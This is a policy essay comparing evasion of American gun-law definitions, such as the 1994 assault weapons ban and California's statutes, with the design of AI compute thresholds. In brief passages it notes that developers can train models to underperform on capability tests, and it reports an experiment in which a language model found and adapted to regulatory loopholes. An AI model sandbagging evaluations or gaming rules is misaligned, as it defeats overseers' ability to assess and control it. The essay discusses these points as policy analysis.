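# How legal definitions of guns were evaded, and what that means for AI compute thresholds

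## How a law defines a class of technology

A law that restricts a kind of object has to define which objects it covers. American gun law has faced this problem since the National Firearms Act of 1934, which put machine guns and a few other weapons under special federal control. Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence now face it too. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Thousands of models exist, and most of the new rules target a handful of the most capable, usually called frontier models, which might, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon.

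*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a company that cannot tell whether a law covers it may spend money on duties it does not have or break the law without knowing. But if the definition is precise, companies may design products to fall just outside it, as gun makers have done for decades.

### Five kinds of definition

The most direct method is a named list, which covers products by maker and model. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 contained one and extended it to copies of the listed guns. An inspector can apply a named list by reading the markings on a gun. But people can dispute what counts as a copy, and a manufacturer can release a new model faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The closest equivalent in AI law is the European Commission's power, under the European Union's AI Act, to designate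 a single model as posing "systemic risk". American chemical law uses a list in the opposite way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of known chemicals, and any substance missing from it counts as new and needs a license, so the rule covers novel products from the start.

The 1994 ban also used a features test, which covers any product with a set number of listed features. A semi-automatic rifle (one that fires once per pull of the trigger and reloads itself) was banned if it took a detachable magazine and had at least two features from a short list that included a bayonet mount. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, had a comparable list for AI. Its criteria included broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, usefulness in many contexts and, generally, self-supervision, in which a model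 learns by predicting missing pieces of its own training text. An inspector can check for features with little judgment. But a maker can remove a feature, and how much that matters depends on whether the feature contributed to the danger.

A functional definition covers a thing by what it does. The 1934 act defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) quote in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, depends on whether the model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Cosmetic changes do not defeat a definition like this, but it takes more work to apply, because somebody has to test the thing, and more to contest, because the parties can dispute each word. The Supreme Court had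 to settle in 2024 whether a rifle with a bump stock, an accessory that speeds up firing, counts as a machine gun. Testing is harder still with AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists the difficulties: no standard tests exist, two competent evaluators can reach different results, a developer can train a model to score badly on purpose, and showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one.

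A definition based on a measured number is easier to apply. A rifle falls under the 1934 act if its barrel is shorter than 16 inches, and anyone with a tape measure can check. The AI counterpart is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 operations, and several American state laws set it at 10^26. Disputes about a number tend to be limited to how to measure it. The drawback is that the exact cutoff is arbitrary, since a 15.9-inch barrel is no deadlier than a 16.1-inch one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that every threshold has this problem, because most risks rise continuously and a threshold cuts them at one point.

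Under a multi-factor test, an official weighs several criteria, none of them decisive. In 2023 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which classifies guns under federal law, adopted such a test for pistols with an arm brace. The criteria included weight, length and the maker's advertising. A federal judge threw out the rule the next year. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission seven criteria for designating a model, including its number of parameters, test scores and number of users. A maker cannot escape such a test by changing one item. The drawback is that makers and owners can't be sure beforehand how an official will weigh the criteria, and that uncertainty is an obvious ground for a lawsuit.

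Most statutes mix these kinds, and the choice between "and" and "or" can matter as much as the criteria. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed later that year, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* able to match the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million to train. The drafters' worry had shifted from missing dangerous models to covering harmless ones.

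Whether a definition survives in court also depends on who wrote it. In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor", a term in an energy statute, to mean a motor of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower is not small. The court upheld the rule in 2011 because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A definition that an agency writes without clear authority from Congress is now easier to overturn, and this applies to the ATF as much as to any future AI regulator.

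### Training compute and why regulators chose it

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to make an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works; the total resembles the distance a car has covered, and the chip's rate its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate 10^26 operations would take some 530,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips running flat out for a year. (Newer chips are much faster, and no real training run reaches the rated speed.)

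The case for using compute as the threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate it from the model's design or from hardware records, and has to estimate it before training to budget for chips. Duties such as guarding against theft can therefore begin before the model exists, while test results are available only afterwards. Outsiders can also check the figure, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and need not see the model's design. Outside checks matter because self-assessment can fail. Bommasani and colleagues recall that an earlier AI rule in New York let each company decide whether it was covered, which led to widespread "null compliance." Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, against $7 million for 10^25, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

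Compute thresholds rely on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models make fewer prediction errors as developers add compute, data and parameters together. Fewer errors generally mean more ability, though ability does not rise smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. More ability also means more risk, depending on who uses the model and what defenses exist. Compute therefore measures risk only indirectly, and Heim and Koessler, who favor thresholds, still call it a very crude proxy.

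Critics suspect that governments chose compute thresholds mainly for convenience. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, borrows a term from the political scientist James C. Scott to argue that governments adopt measures that make a messy reality "legible" to them, whether or not those measures last. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that policy came to define the frontier by inputs instead of by effects seen in actual use. Wang, Barocas and colleagues probably have the better explanation. General-purpose models share no common use, so a regulator who wants one rule for all of them has little to base it on except technical properties such as size and compute. Guns, by contrast, all do roughly one thing, which is why a legislature could describe a machine gun in a sentence.

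There is also disagreement about which compute should count toward a threshold. The EU's AI Act suggests counting all the compute used on a model before release, including compute for generating synthetic training data and for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that run and fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. But they also report that improvements made after the main run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that companies may find "creative ways" to count compute, and no industry standard yet exists to prevent this.

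### A trigger for duties, or a ban

Crossing a compute threshold is legal but brings extra duties. Under Executive Order 14110, a company whose model crossed the threshold had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's parameters and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and requires more, including evaluations, steps to reduce systemic risk and reports of serious incidents. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, SB 1047 would not have forbidden anyone to create or use a model above its threshold, though opponents described the bill as a ban.

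Legal definitions of guns mostly serve to ban the guns they cover. The 1994 ban made it a crime to manufacture such guns, although existing ones stayed legal, which is called grandfathering. But a rifle with a barrel under 16 inches is still legal under federal law if the owner registers it and gets approval first. Some AI proposals would also go further than present law, either by banning training above a second, higher compute threshold or by requiring developers to get a permit before training.

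A gun maker whose rifle falls under a ban can no longer sell it, while an AI developer whose model crosses a threshold keeps the model and takes on tests, reports and security costs, which are small beside a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars. So the gun record probably overstates how hard AI companies will work to stay below a threshold that triggers only these requirements. It would be a much better guide if the law banned models above the threshold.

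Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb is that a cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. They want compute to serve as a first filter, with closer tests of ability then deciding what safeguards a model needs. Bommasani and colleagues also reject compute as the sole criterion, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as serving different purposes, so that none can replace another. By Heim and Koessler's rule, the 1994 features test was too crude a measure to carry criminal penalties.

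### What counts as evasion

People who say a definition "was evaded" may mean one of three things. Someone may break the law, for example by owning an unregistered short-barreled rifle or understating a model's training compute. A manufacturer may redesign a product to fall outside the definition and then sell it openly. Or buyers may switch to a substitute that the law never covered, such as a different rifle that does the same job or an AI model below the compute threshold. Only the first is an offense, so better policing does not prevent the other two.

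Breaking a law and designing around it often go together. *Can We Rely on Law*, a 2026 essay on loopholes, gives the example of the "pocket battleships" that Germany designed to fit the tonnage limit in the Treaty of Versailles. The builders also understated the ships' tonnage.

People disagree about whether redesigning a product to fall outside a legal definition exploits a loophole or complies with the law. Those who see a loophole start from the law's purpose. The legislature wanted fewer of a certain kind of gun, and the maker sold the same gun without the bayonet mount. Those who see compliance start from the text. They argue that lawmakers chose the line and could have put it elsewhere, that a citizen facing prison is entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, and that a maker who removes the listed part has done what the statute required. Much of the disagreement is factual,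 about whether the change removed what made the product dangerous. If it did, the law worked, and if it didn't, the drafters picked the wrong feature.

Compute seems at first to be a good basis for a legal definition. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute without changing methods gets a weaker model, which is the result the law was meant to produce. The argument fails once methods change. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce a small model with much of the larger one's ability, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Developers also want to save compute because it costs money, and Hyperdimensional's main objection is that a threshold gives them one more incentive to do so. Few gun makers had a commercial reason to drop bayonet mounts before 1994. With AI, it will often be impossible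 to say whether a company trained below the threshold to avoid the law or to save money.

Lawmakers can answer redesign with a vaguer rule. Many countries' tax laws allow courts to disregard a transaction whose purpose was to avoid tax. Such rules are less predictable, because people learn what they mean only after a judge has applied them. Redesign may also be getting easier. *Can We Rely on Law* reports an experiment in which Wei Liu and colleagues placed a fairly small language model in simulations governed by historical regulations. The model rediscovered about 61 percent of the known loopholes without being prompted to, and when the researchers patched them, it adapted to the new wording. The loopholes were already on record, so the model may have memorized some of them, but memorization does not easily explain the adaptation.

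### Earlier comparisons, and three tests

Few writers have compared gun law with AI law. In a 2025 online discussion about how to word a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, one participant cited the 1994 assault weapons ban as proof that a simple slogan can come first and the legal detail later. The original poster replied that the detail, with its named models, features and magazine limit, made the ban usable as law. A third participant thought that much of the ban was about the guns' appearance, and that a treaty against dangerous AI should copy nuclear non-proliferation instead.

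Other mentions are briefer. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, discusses the claim that restricting downloadable models would hinder only the law-abiding, and compares it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. *OSD 384*, an issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, is titled "AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment". Longer historical comparisons tend to use other technologies. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws on the Industrial Revolution, and *Can We Rely on Law* draws on export controls and arms treaties. No published study appears to examine what each gun definition implies for AI thresholds, so applying lessons from one field to the other is mostly inference.

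Three tests make the comparison more exact. The first, decomposition, is whether a definition still works when someone splits the regulated thing into parts, steps or owners, none of which meets the definition alone. Unfinished receivers raise this problem in gun law, because federal law treats the receiver, or frame, as the gun itself, and an unfinished one may fall outside the definition. In banking, the equivalent is structuring, when a customer breaks up a large cash deposit to stay under a reporting limit. Some AI policy writers want regulators to watch for the same pattern in computing use below the threshold.

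The second test is definitional drift, a growing gap between what a definition covers and what its drafters meant it to cover. Drift can come from changes in the technology. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that laws based on training compute will become less effective if AI capabilities start to grow by other means. Drift can also come from officials, as when the ATF changed its position on bump stocks while the statute stayed the same.

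The third test concerns home-built systems, meaning guns or AI models that people make or alter without a licensed or regulated producer. Federal law requires a license to manufacture guns for sale, but generally not to make one at home for personal use. The nearest equivalent in AI is altering an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This may take only a small fraction of the compute used to train the original, and a duty that applies to very large training runs does not cover the person who does it.

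## The United States assault weapons ban of 1994

The federal assault weapons ban took effect on September 13, 1994 and expired on September 13, 2004. Congress had debated such a law since January 1989, when a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California, with a semi-automatic version of the AK-47 military rifle. The act made it a crime to manufacture, transfer or possess guns that met its definition of a "semiautomatic assault weapon", or ammunition magazines that held more than 10 rounds. Congress also ordered a study of the law's effects, so there is better evidence on this definition than on most.

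### Two definitions of an assault weapon

The first definition was a list of nine named groups of guns, including the Colt AR-15, the Uzi, civilian versions of the AK-47 and the TEC-9 pistol. It also covered "copies or duplicates" of these guns in any caliber. An early draft banned "substantial substitutes" as well, but legislators dropped those words to widen support for the bill, according to *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004). Federal officials then read "copies" to mean exact copies, so the list covered very few guns introduced after 1994. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) describes small changes that were enough for a gun to no longer count as a copy, such as shortening the barrel by a few millimeters or replacing the pistol grip with a thumb hole in the stock.

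The second definition, the features test, was supposed to cover the rest. A semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine counted as an assault weapon if it had any two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a pistol grip protruding below the firing mechanism, a bayonet mount, a flash hider or a barrel threaded for one, and a grenade launcher. Pistols had a different list of five, including a magazine that attaches outside the grip, a threaded barrel, a heat shroud on the barrel and a weight above 50 ounces, and shotguns had a list of four.

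The statute named only 18 models and variations, plus shotguns with revolving cylinders. By December 1997 the ATF's technical staff had identified 118 that met one of the law's two definitions. The total includes other companies' exact copies and guns banned under the features test, and counts each caliber of a model separately. Congress also exempted several hundred hunting and sporting guns by name, including the Ruger Mini-14, a semi-automatic rifle that can take large magazines made for military rifles. The exemption did not cover a Mini-14 with a folding stock.

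### How the AR-15 and the TEC-9 became legal

The AR-15 is the civilian version of the Army's M-16, and the ban listed Colt's version by name. Koper and colleagues' table of legal substitutes lists the Colt Sporter, Match H-Bar and Target models as its successors. The Match Target H-Bar had no threaded barrel, no bayonet mount, and no flash hider, which gives a shooter some concealment at night. It kept the pistol grip because the features test allowed one feature. It fired the same ammunition as the banned rifle, once per pull of the trigger, and accepted the same magazines, including those made for the M-16.

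The TEC-9, a cheap pistol made by Intratec, turned up in crime more often than any other gun the law covered. Intratec replaced it with the AB-10, short for "after ban". The new pistol lacked the threaded barrel, which takes a silencer, and the shroud, which lets a shooter hold the barrel area during rapid fire without getting burned. It was otherwise the same gun, with the magazine still outside the grip, and it accepted the TEC-9's old 32-round magazines. The missing features had slight practical use, but removing them did not change the rate of fire or the capacity.

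The two successors sold very differently. Output of AR-15-type rifles fell 51 percent between 1993–94 and 1996–97, then rose 156 percent by 1999–2000, and companies made more of them in 1999 than in 1994. Output of the pistols fell 80 percent and then another 35 percent over the same periods, and Intratec went out of business after 1999. Handgun sales were already dropping as crime fell, but total handgun production fell only 47 percent in the first period. Koper and colleagues suggest that rifle buyers, mostly hunters and target shooters, were content with the stripped-down version while pistol buyers were not. If so, the features test reduced sales where customers cared about the features, even though the features had little to do with how the gun worked.

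### The import rule of 1989 and its repair in 1998

A similar features test already applied to foreign guns. Since 1968, federal law has required most imported guns to be "generally recognized as particularly suitable for or readily adaptable to sporting purposes". For years the ATF had little reason to apply this test to rifles, because nearly all imported rifles were conventional hunting guns. After the Stockton shooting it suspended imports of certain rifles, and in July the ATF (1989) announced that it would make the suspension permanent.

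To do this, the agency turned a vague phrase about sport into a list of eight physical features: a detachable magazine, a folding or telescoping stock, a separate pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor, a bipod, a grenade launcher and night sights. Any one of these except the detachable magazine was enough to bar a semi-automatic rifle. The 1994 law adopted much of this list but loosened the test, so that a domestic rifle was illegal only if it had two features besides the magazine.

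Foreign manufacturers removed every feature on the list except the detachable magazine, and the ATF, applying its own standard, let the rifles in. Imports of the modified rifles that could take large military magazines rose from 19,147 in 1991 to 191,341 in 1993, until a trade embargo on Chinese guns reduced them. When the ATF reviewed the rifles in 1998, it counted at least 59 modified models, 39 of them based on the AK-47. Importers had by then applied to bring in a million more rifles.

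President Clinton froze the permits in November 1997, and by April 1998 the agency had added another disqualifying feature: the ability to accept a large magazine designed for a military assault rifle. The 1989 list had left out this feature, the one makers most wanted to keep. The change disqualified 58 of the models. Police requests to trace the sales history of these rifles fell from 1,227 in 1998 to 865 in 2002, while trace requests for guns in general rose.

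The repair took five months because an agency wrote the rule. Amending the 1994 statute in the same way would have taken an act of Congress, and Congress never passed one. But officials can also cause definitional drift in an agency rule, without changing its wording, by how they apply it. A study summarized by NCJRS (1998), a Justice Department research library, criticized the ATF for judging imported rifles one by one instead of treating assault weapons as a class. Giffords' *Issue new criteria to enforce the “sporting purposes” requirement* (2020) quotes three senators who complained in 2011 that nobody had enforced the import test aggressively since the Clinton years. The 1998 tightening also rested on the "unusually broad discretion" that a federal appeals court found in the 1968 act, and courts may be slower to find such discretion after *Loper Bright*.

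### A limit on magazines

The other half of the 1994 law set a numerical limit, banning any magazine that held more than 10 rounds, whatever gun it fitted. This definition has an advantage over the features test because, if the danger of these guns lies in firing many rounds without a pause, a maker cannot remove the regulated property without also removing the danger. Koper and colleagues call the large magazine arguably the most important functional feature of most assault weapons.

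The limit on large magazines also covered many more guns than the ban on assault weapons. About 40 percent of the semi-automatic handgun models on sale before the ban, and most of the semi-automatic rifle models, came with a large magazine or had a version that did. Guns with large magazines made up 14 to 26 percent of crime guns in the places researchers had studied, compared with about 2 percent for assault weapons.

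The ban had a weakness because a magazine is a separate part from the gun. The AB-10 was legal because it had only one listed feature, and a 32-round magazine from 1993 was legal because it was made before the ban. Together they did what the TEC-9 had done. This was a mild case of decomposition, and it was possible only because old magazines remained on the market.

### Guns and magazines made before the ban

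The ban exempted assault weapons and large magazines made before September 13, 1994, so owners could keep and sell them. Americans then owned more than 1.5 million assault weapons and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines. The industry estimated that there were at least 25 million large magazines, counting spares and those fitted to guns. A draft of the bill would have required people to register later sales of the exempted guns, but legislators dropped the requirement.

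The exemption also encouraged companies to add to the stock while the bill was in Congress. Dealers and collectors expected the guns to become collectors' items, prices rose by more than 50 percent in 1993 and 1994, and manufacturers responded by making more. Roth and Koper estimate that output of five leading lines of assault weapons, together with their legal substitutes, averaged 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993 and reached 204,000 in 1994, an increase larger than an average year's output. Production of two popular brands of cheap pistol that the bill did not cover fell by about 35 percent over the same period. Once the law took effect, the price of the banned guns dropped sharply because there were so many of them and legal versions were arriving.

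The ban was supposed to price criminals out as the old guns grew scarce, but a glut delayed the scarcity for years. The problem was worse for magazines. Importers could bring in foreign ones if they certified that the magazines were made before the ban, which American officials could hardly check. From 1994 through 2000, 4.8 million arrived, and the government had approved 47 million. Handgun magazine prices did rise steeply and stayed high through 1998, but a magazine for a $260 TEC-9 had cost less than $20, so even doubling the price would not have deterred many buyers.

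An AI law that exempted models released before a certain date would probably set off a similar rush to release models before the deadline. The exempt models might also be harder to get rid of than exempt guns and magazines, which wear out, because people can copy a downloadable model without limit. This is an inference from the gun case, and no AI law has tested it.

### Did crime with the banned guns fall?

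In an evaluation finished in 2004, Koper and colleagues examined the ban's effects first on prices and production, then on criminals' use of the banned guns, and last on how deadly shootings were. The best available evidence of what criminals were carrying was the guns that police recovered, so they compared recovery records from six localities before and after the ban, leaving out 1994. Because gun crime was falling generally in the 1990s, they measured assault weapons as a share of all recovered guns instead of counting them.

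| Locality and guns counted | Years compared | Share before | Share after | Change | Change if legal substitutes count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all recovered | 1992–93, 1995–2000 | 1.88% | 1.25% | −34% | −29% |
| Miami-Dade, all recovered | 1990–93, 1995–2000 | 2.53% | 1.71% | −32% | −30% |
| St. Louis, all recovered | 1992–93, 1995–2003 | 1.33% | 0.91% | −32% | −24% |
| Boston, all recovered | 1991–93, 2000–02 | 2.16% | 0.60% | −72% | −60% |
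| Milwaukee, murder cases | 1991–93, 1995–98 | 5.91% | 4.91% | −17% | +2% |
| Anchorage area, serious crimes | 1987–93, 1995–2000 | 3.57% | 2.13% | −40% | −40% |

The share fell in all six places, by 17 to 72 percent. Some of the samples are tiny, with 15 guns before the ban and 13 after in Milwaukee, and 60 and 11 in Boston. The last column matters most for the question of definitions because it also counts AB-10s and similar guns. Outside Milwaukee, criminals did not simply switch to the legal versions.

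Most of the fall was in assault pistols. In Baltimore, Miami and St. Louis, where there were enough guns to separate the two types, assault pistols dropped by 34 to 40 percent. The common domestic rifles fell 24 percent in Baltimore, which could be chance, and rose 37 percent in Miami and 10 percent in St. Louis. These rifles made up well under 1 percent of crime guns in all three cities. Some of the rifles counted as banned in the later years were probably legal, because the maker had kept the old model name and police recorded guns by name. Police records also did not show how many owners had put a banned feature back on a legal gun at home, so the study provides no evidence on the home-built problem.

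National data show a larger, often-quoted fall. Assault weapons went from 5.4 percent of the guns police asked the ATF to trace in 1992–93 to 1.6 percent in 2001–02, a drop of 70 percent. Much of this drop may have come from police tracing a larger share of the guns they recovered, as trace requests grew more than fivefold between 1991 and 2002. Suppose a department recovers 100 guns, two of them assault weapons, and traces only the 20 that look interesting, including one of the assault weapons. Assault weapons are then 5 percent of its traces. If it starts to trace every gun, they fall to 2 percent, even though it recovers the same guns. Still, traces of assault weapons also fell faster than traces of other guns in the years when tracing was flat or declining, which supports the findings from the six localities.

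Large magazines did not become less common in crime, as assault weapons did. In Milwaukee murder cases, guns with large magazines rose from 21 percent of recovered guns before the ban to 32 percent in 1995–98. In Baltimore they stayed at about 14 percent of guns linked to violent crime. Anchorage's figures for handguns showed no clear trend, and Louisville, which had records only from 1996, showed a level similar to the other cities. Koper and colleagues concluded that the continued use of other guns with large magazines had probably offset any benefit from fewer assault weapons. The share of gun crimes that ended in a death also did not fall. It was about 2.9 percent in 1992–93 and 2.94 percent in 2001–02.

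### Why a large percentage fall meant so little

If assault weapons were used in 2 percent of gun crimes before the ban, they were used in 20 of every 1,000. A 40 percent fall, a reasonable middle estimate, would reduce the 20 to 12. Offenders in the other 8 cases presumably used a different gun, so there would still be about 1,000 gun crimes. Boston's 72 percent fall would reduce the 20 to 5 or 6. Even a ban that removed every assault weapon in the country could have changed the weapon used in only 20 of every 1,000 gun crimes.

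Koper and colleagues did the same calculation for the whole country. Police recorded roughly 358,000 gun murders, robberies and assaults in 2002, so a drop in assault weapons' share from 2 percent to 1.2 percent means almost 2,900 fewer committed with those weapons. They warn that this does not mean 2,900 fewer crimes, since attackers could use other guns. Any benefit would come from attackers hitting fewer people with the replacement guns.

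A 40 percent fall in the share of crimes involving large magazines, from a starting level of 20 percent, would have affected 80 crimes in 1,000, ten times as many as the same fall for assault weapons. But most attackers fire only a few shots. In a study of handgun attacks in Jersey City, between 2.5 and 3 percent of the incidents with gunfire involved more than 10 shots, and those incidents accounted for 4.7 percent of the gunshot victims. This suggests that a perfect magazine limit could reduce the number of gunshot victims by roughly 5 percent at most, though the estimate rests on six incidents in one city.

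### The case for the ban and the case against it

Supporters of the ban argue that the guns descend from weapons designed for soldiers, and that pistol grips and barrel shrouds help a shooter control rapid fire. They also note that among young handgun buyers in California, 2 percent of those with no criminal history chose an assault pistol, compared with 10 percent of those who had faced two or more charges of serious violence. They argue that the guns' 2 percent share of all gun crime understates the problem, because they account for a larger share of killings of police officers and of mass shootings.

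Opponents reply that a semi-automatic rifle with a bayonet mount fires exactly as fast as one without. *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, a Congressional Research Service briefing from December 2004, covers this argument along with opponents' claims that many law-abiding people use the guns for hunting, target shooting and self-defense, and that the ban was a step toward wider restrictions. The briefing also gives reasons for caution about the crime data, since police recover only a small share of crime guns and the researchers used cities that had usable records instead of a random sample.

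The evidence on features favors the ban's opponents. Koper and colleagues found little if any evidence on whether removing grips, stocks or flash hiders prevents injuries. They thought folding stocks and pistol grips were the features most likely to matter, but most of the legal AR-15-type rifles kept the grip. The supporters' case is stronger on magazines, where the evidence comes largely from mass shootings. Between 1984 and 1993 there were 15 shootings in which a gunman killed at least six people or wounded at least twelve. The average number of victims was 29 in the six where the gunman had an assault weapon or another semi-automatic with a large magazine, and 13 in the other nine. Gunmen who intend to kill many people may well choose such guns, and 15 cases are too few to adjust for that. A survey of state prisoners who had fired at someone found that those with assault weapons were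 no more likely to have hit anyone than those with other guns.

Gunmen have used AR-15-type rifles in some of the worst shootings since the ban expired, including those at schools in Newtown in 2012 and Uvalde in 2022. This is why mass shootings now dominate the argument over the ban. But these shootings do not show how many people a renewed ban would save, because the 1994 law left very similar rifles on sale.

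Both supporters and opponents of the ban have cited Koper's work in their favor. Farley (2013), in *Did the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban Work?*, checked two such claims. Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association told a Senate committee that studies had proved the ban had no impact on crime, but the researchers had not established this. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who sponsored the 1994 ban and was proposing a new one, credited the old one with a 6.7 percent cut in gun murders. That figure was the gap between actual and projected murder rates in 15 states in 1995. Roth and Koper could not rule out that the gap was due to chance, and with one year of data their method could have missed even a 20 percent effect.

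Koper told a conference in January 2013 that the ban's exemptions had kept it from having a discernible effect on gun crime while it lasted, and that a longer ban might eventually reduce shootings by less than 5 percent. He added that a 1 percent reduction would still mean about 650 fewer people shot each year. Congress let the law lapse in 2004, when most of the exempt magazines were still in circulation. Federal courts upheld the law while it was in force, and constitutional challenges since then have focused on state bans.

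## State assault weapon laws and the Supreme Court case of 2026

California passed the first state ban on assault weapons in May 1989, five years before Congress acted, and has rewritten its definition several times since. Congress never amended the federal ban in the ten years it was in force, while California's legislature repeatedly responded to new products, so California's record gives a better idea of how long a response takes and what delays it. Eleven states and the District of Columbia now ban or restrict such guns, according to a Giffords count that Bragg reports in *Supreme Court asks* (2026). On December 2, 2026, the Supreme Court heard argument on whether any government may ban the AR-15.

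### California's definitions, 1989 to 2020

| Wording that people designed around | What they sold instead | The state's reply | Time the reply took |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of named makes and models (1989) | Near-identical guns under other names | A one-feature test (1999) | 10 years |
| AR-15 and AK "series" guns, which courts limited to models the state had listed (2001) | Receivers from makers not on the list, from late 2005 | Repeal of the power to add to the list (2006) | About 1 year |
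| "Detachable magazine", meaning one that comes out without a tool (2000) | Rifles with a "bullet button", from about 2006 | A new definition of a fixed magazine (2016) | About 10 years |
| A rifle with any one listed feature (1999) | Rifles with none of the features | None | – |
| "Rifle", "pistol" and "shotgun" | A gun sold as none of the three (2019) | A new category for other guns (2020) | Under 1 year |

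California's Roberti-Roos Assault Weapons Control Act of 1989 named more than 50 makes and models, including the Colt AR-15. Legislators expected the list to go out of date, so they let the Attorney General ask a county court to declare another gun an assault weapon if it was identical to a listed one except for "slight modifications or enhancements", such as a shorter barrel or a different stock. In 1991 they amended the act to specify that the AR-15 and AK "series" included variants with minor differences, whoever made them. Attorneys General rarely used the court procedure, and gun owners and manufacturers challenged it throughout the 1990s.

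The California Supreme Court settled that challenge in June 2000, in *Kasler v. Lockyer*. The plaintiffs argued that the list was irrational, because it banned some guns and left nearly identical ones on sale, and that the procedure for extending it gave judges a job that belongs to the legislature. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time. The state Department of Justice then published a list of AR-15 and AK variants by maker and model.

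A year later the same court decided *Harrott v. County of Kings*, a dispute over an AK-type rifle that the state had not listed. A trial judge had ruled that the rifle belonged to the AK series. The California Supreme Court held that judges could not decide this themselves, and that a rifle counted as part of a series only after the Attorney General had listed that model. This was fair to owners, who can hardly be expected to judge whether a rifle's differences from an AK-47 are minor. But it also brought back the problem the word "series" was meant to fix, because a rifle could again escape the list by carrying a new maker's name.

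Dealers and buyers noticed this in late 2005 and began to bring in AR-15 receivers, the part that federal law treats as the gun, from companies missing from the list. A bare receiver has no pistol grip or flash hider, so it did not meet the features test either, and the buyer could build it into a rifle that complied. The state could have responded to this decomposition by adding the new receivers to the list. But under the 1989 act, anyone who already owned a newly listed gun could register it and keep it, so each addition would have legalized the receivers that had prompted it. In 2006 the legislature repealed the power to add models and relied on the features test instead.

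The European Commission has a similar power to designate individual AI models. California's experience suggests, though only by analogy, that such a power achieves little if officials rarely use it or if each use exempts what is already on the market. The Commission is better placed on the second point, because designation imposes duties on developers for models they have already released.

### The one-feature test and the bullet button

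California's 1999 law was meant to ban all assault weapons, whatever their name or manufacturer, which the legislature declared had always been its intent. Governor Pete Wilson had vetoed an earlier version in 1998, and his successor, Gray Davis, signed this one. From January 2000, the law banned any semi-automatic rifle that fired centerfire ammunition (the type that nearly all military and large-game rifles use), could take a detachable magazine, and had any one of six features: a protruding pistol grip, a thumbhole stock, a folding or telescoping stock, a grenade or flare launcher, a flash suppressor, or a forward grip.

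Because rifles with one listed feature had passed the federal test, the drafters allowed none. They also added the thumbhole stock to the list and removed the bayonet mount. The law gave existing owners until the end of 2000 to register their rifles, and it banned the sale of magazines holding more than 10 rounds.

The law's reach now depended on the meaning of "detachable magazine", which the statute did not define. In 2000, the Department of Justice issued a regulation that defined a magazine as detachable if someone could remove it without taking the gun's action apart and without using a tool. The regulation counted a bullet as a tool, apparently to protect owners of older rifles with built-in magazines that come loose only with a pointed object.

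Around 2006 a company began selling the bullet button, a recessed magazine release that a shooter could press with the tip of a bullet but not with a finger. A rifle with this part counted as having a fixed magazine under the regulation, so it could have every feature on the list. It worked like an ordinary AR-15 except that changing the magazine took slightly longer.

The state took ten years to respond, mostly because of politics. A bill to ban the device failed in 2012. In 2013 the legislature passed a much broader one, which would have banned nearly all semi-automatic rifles with detachable magazines, whatever their other features. That wording would have been hard to design around, because it regulated a property that shooters wanted. But it also covered many ordinary hunting rifles, so Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it, calling it a blanket ban that would do too little for public safety.

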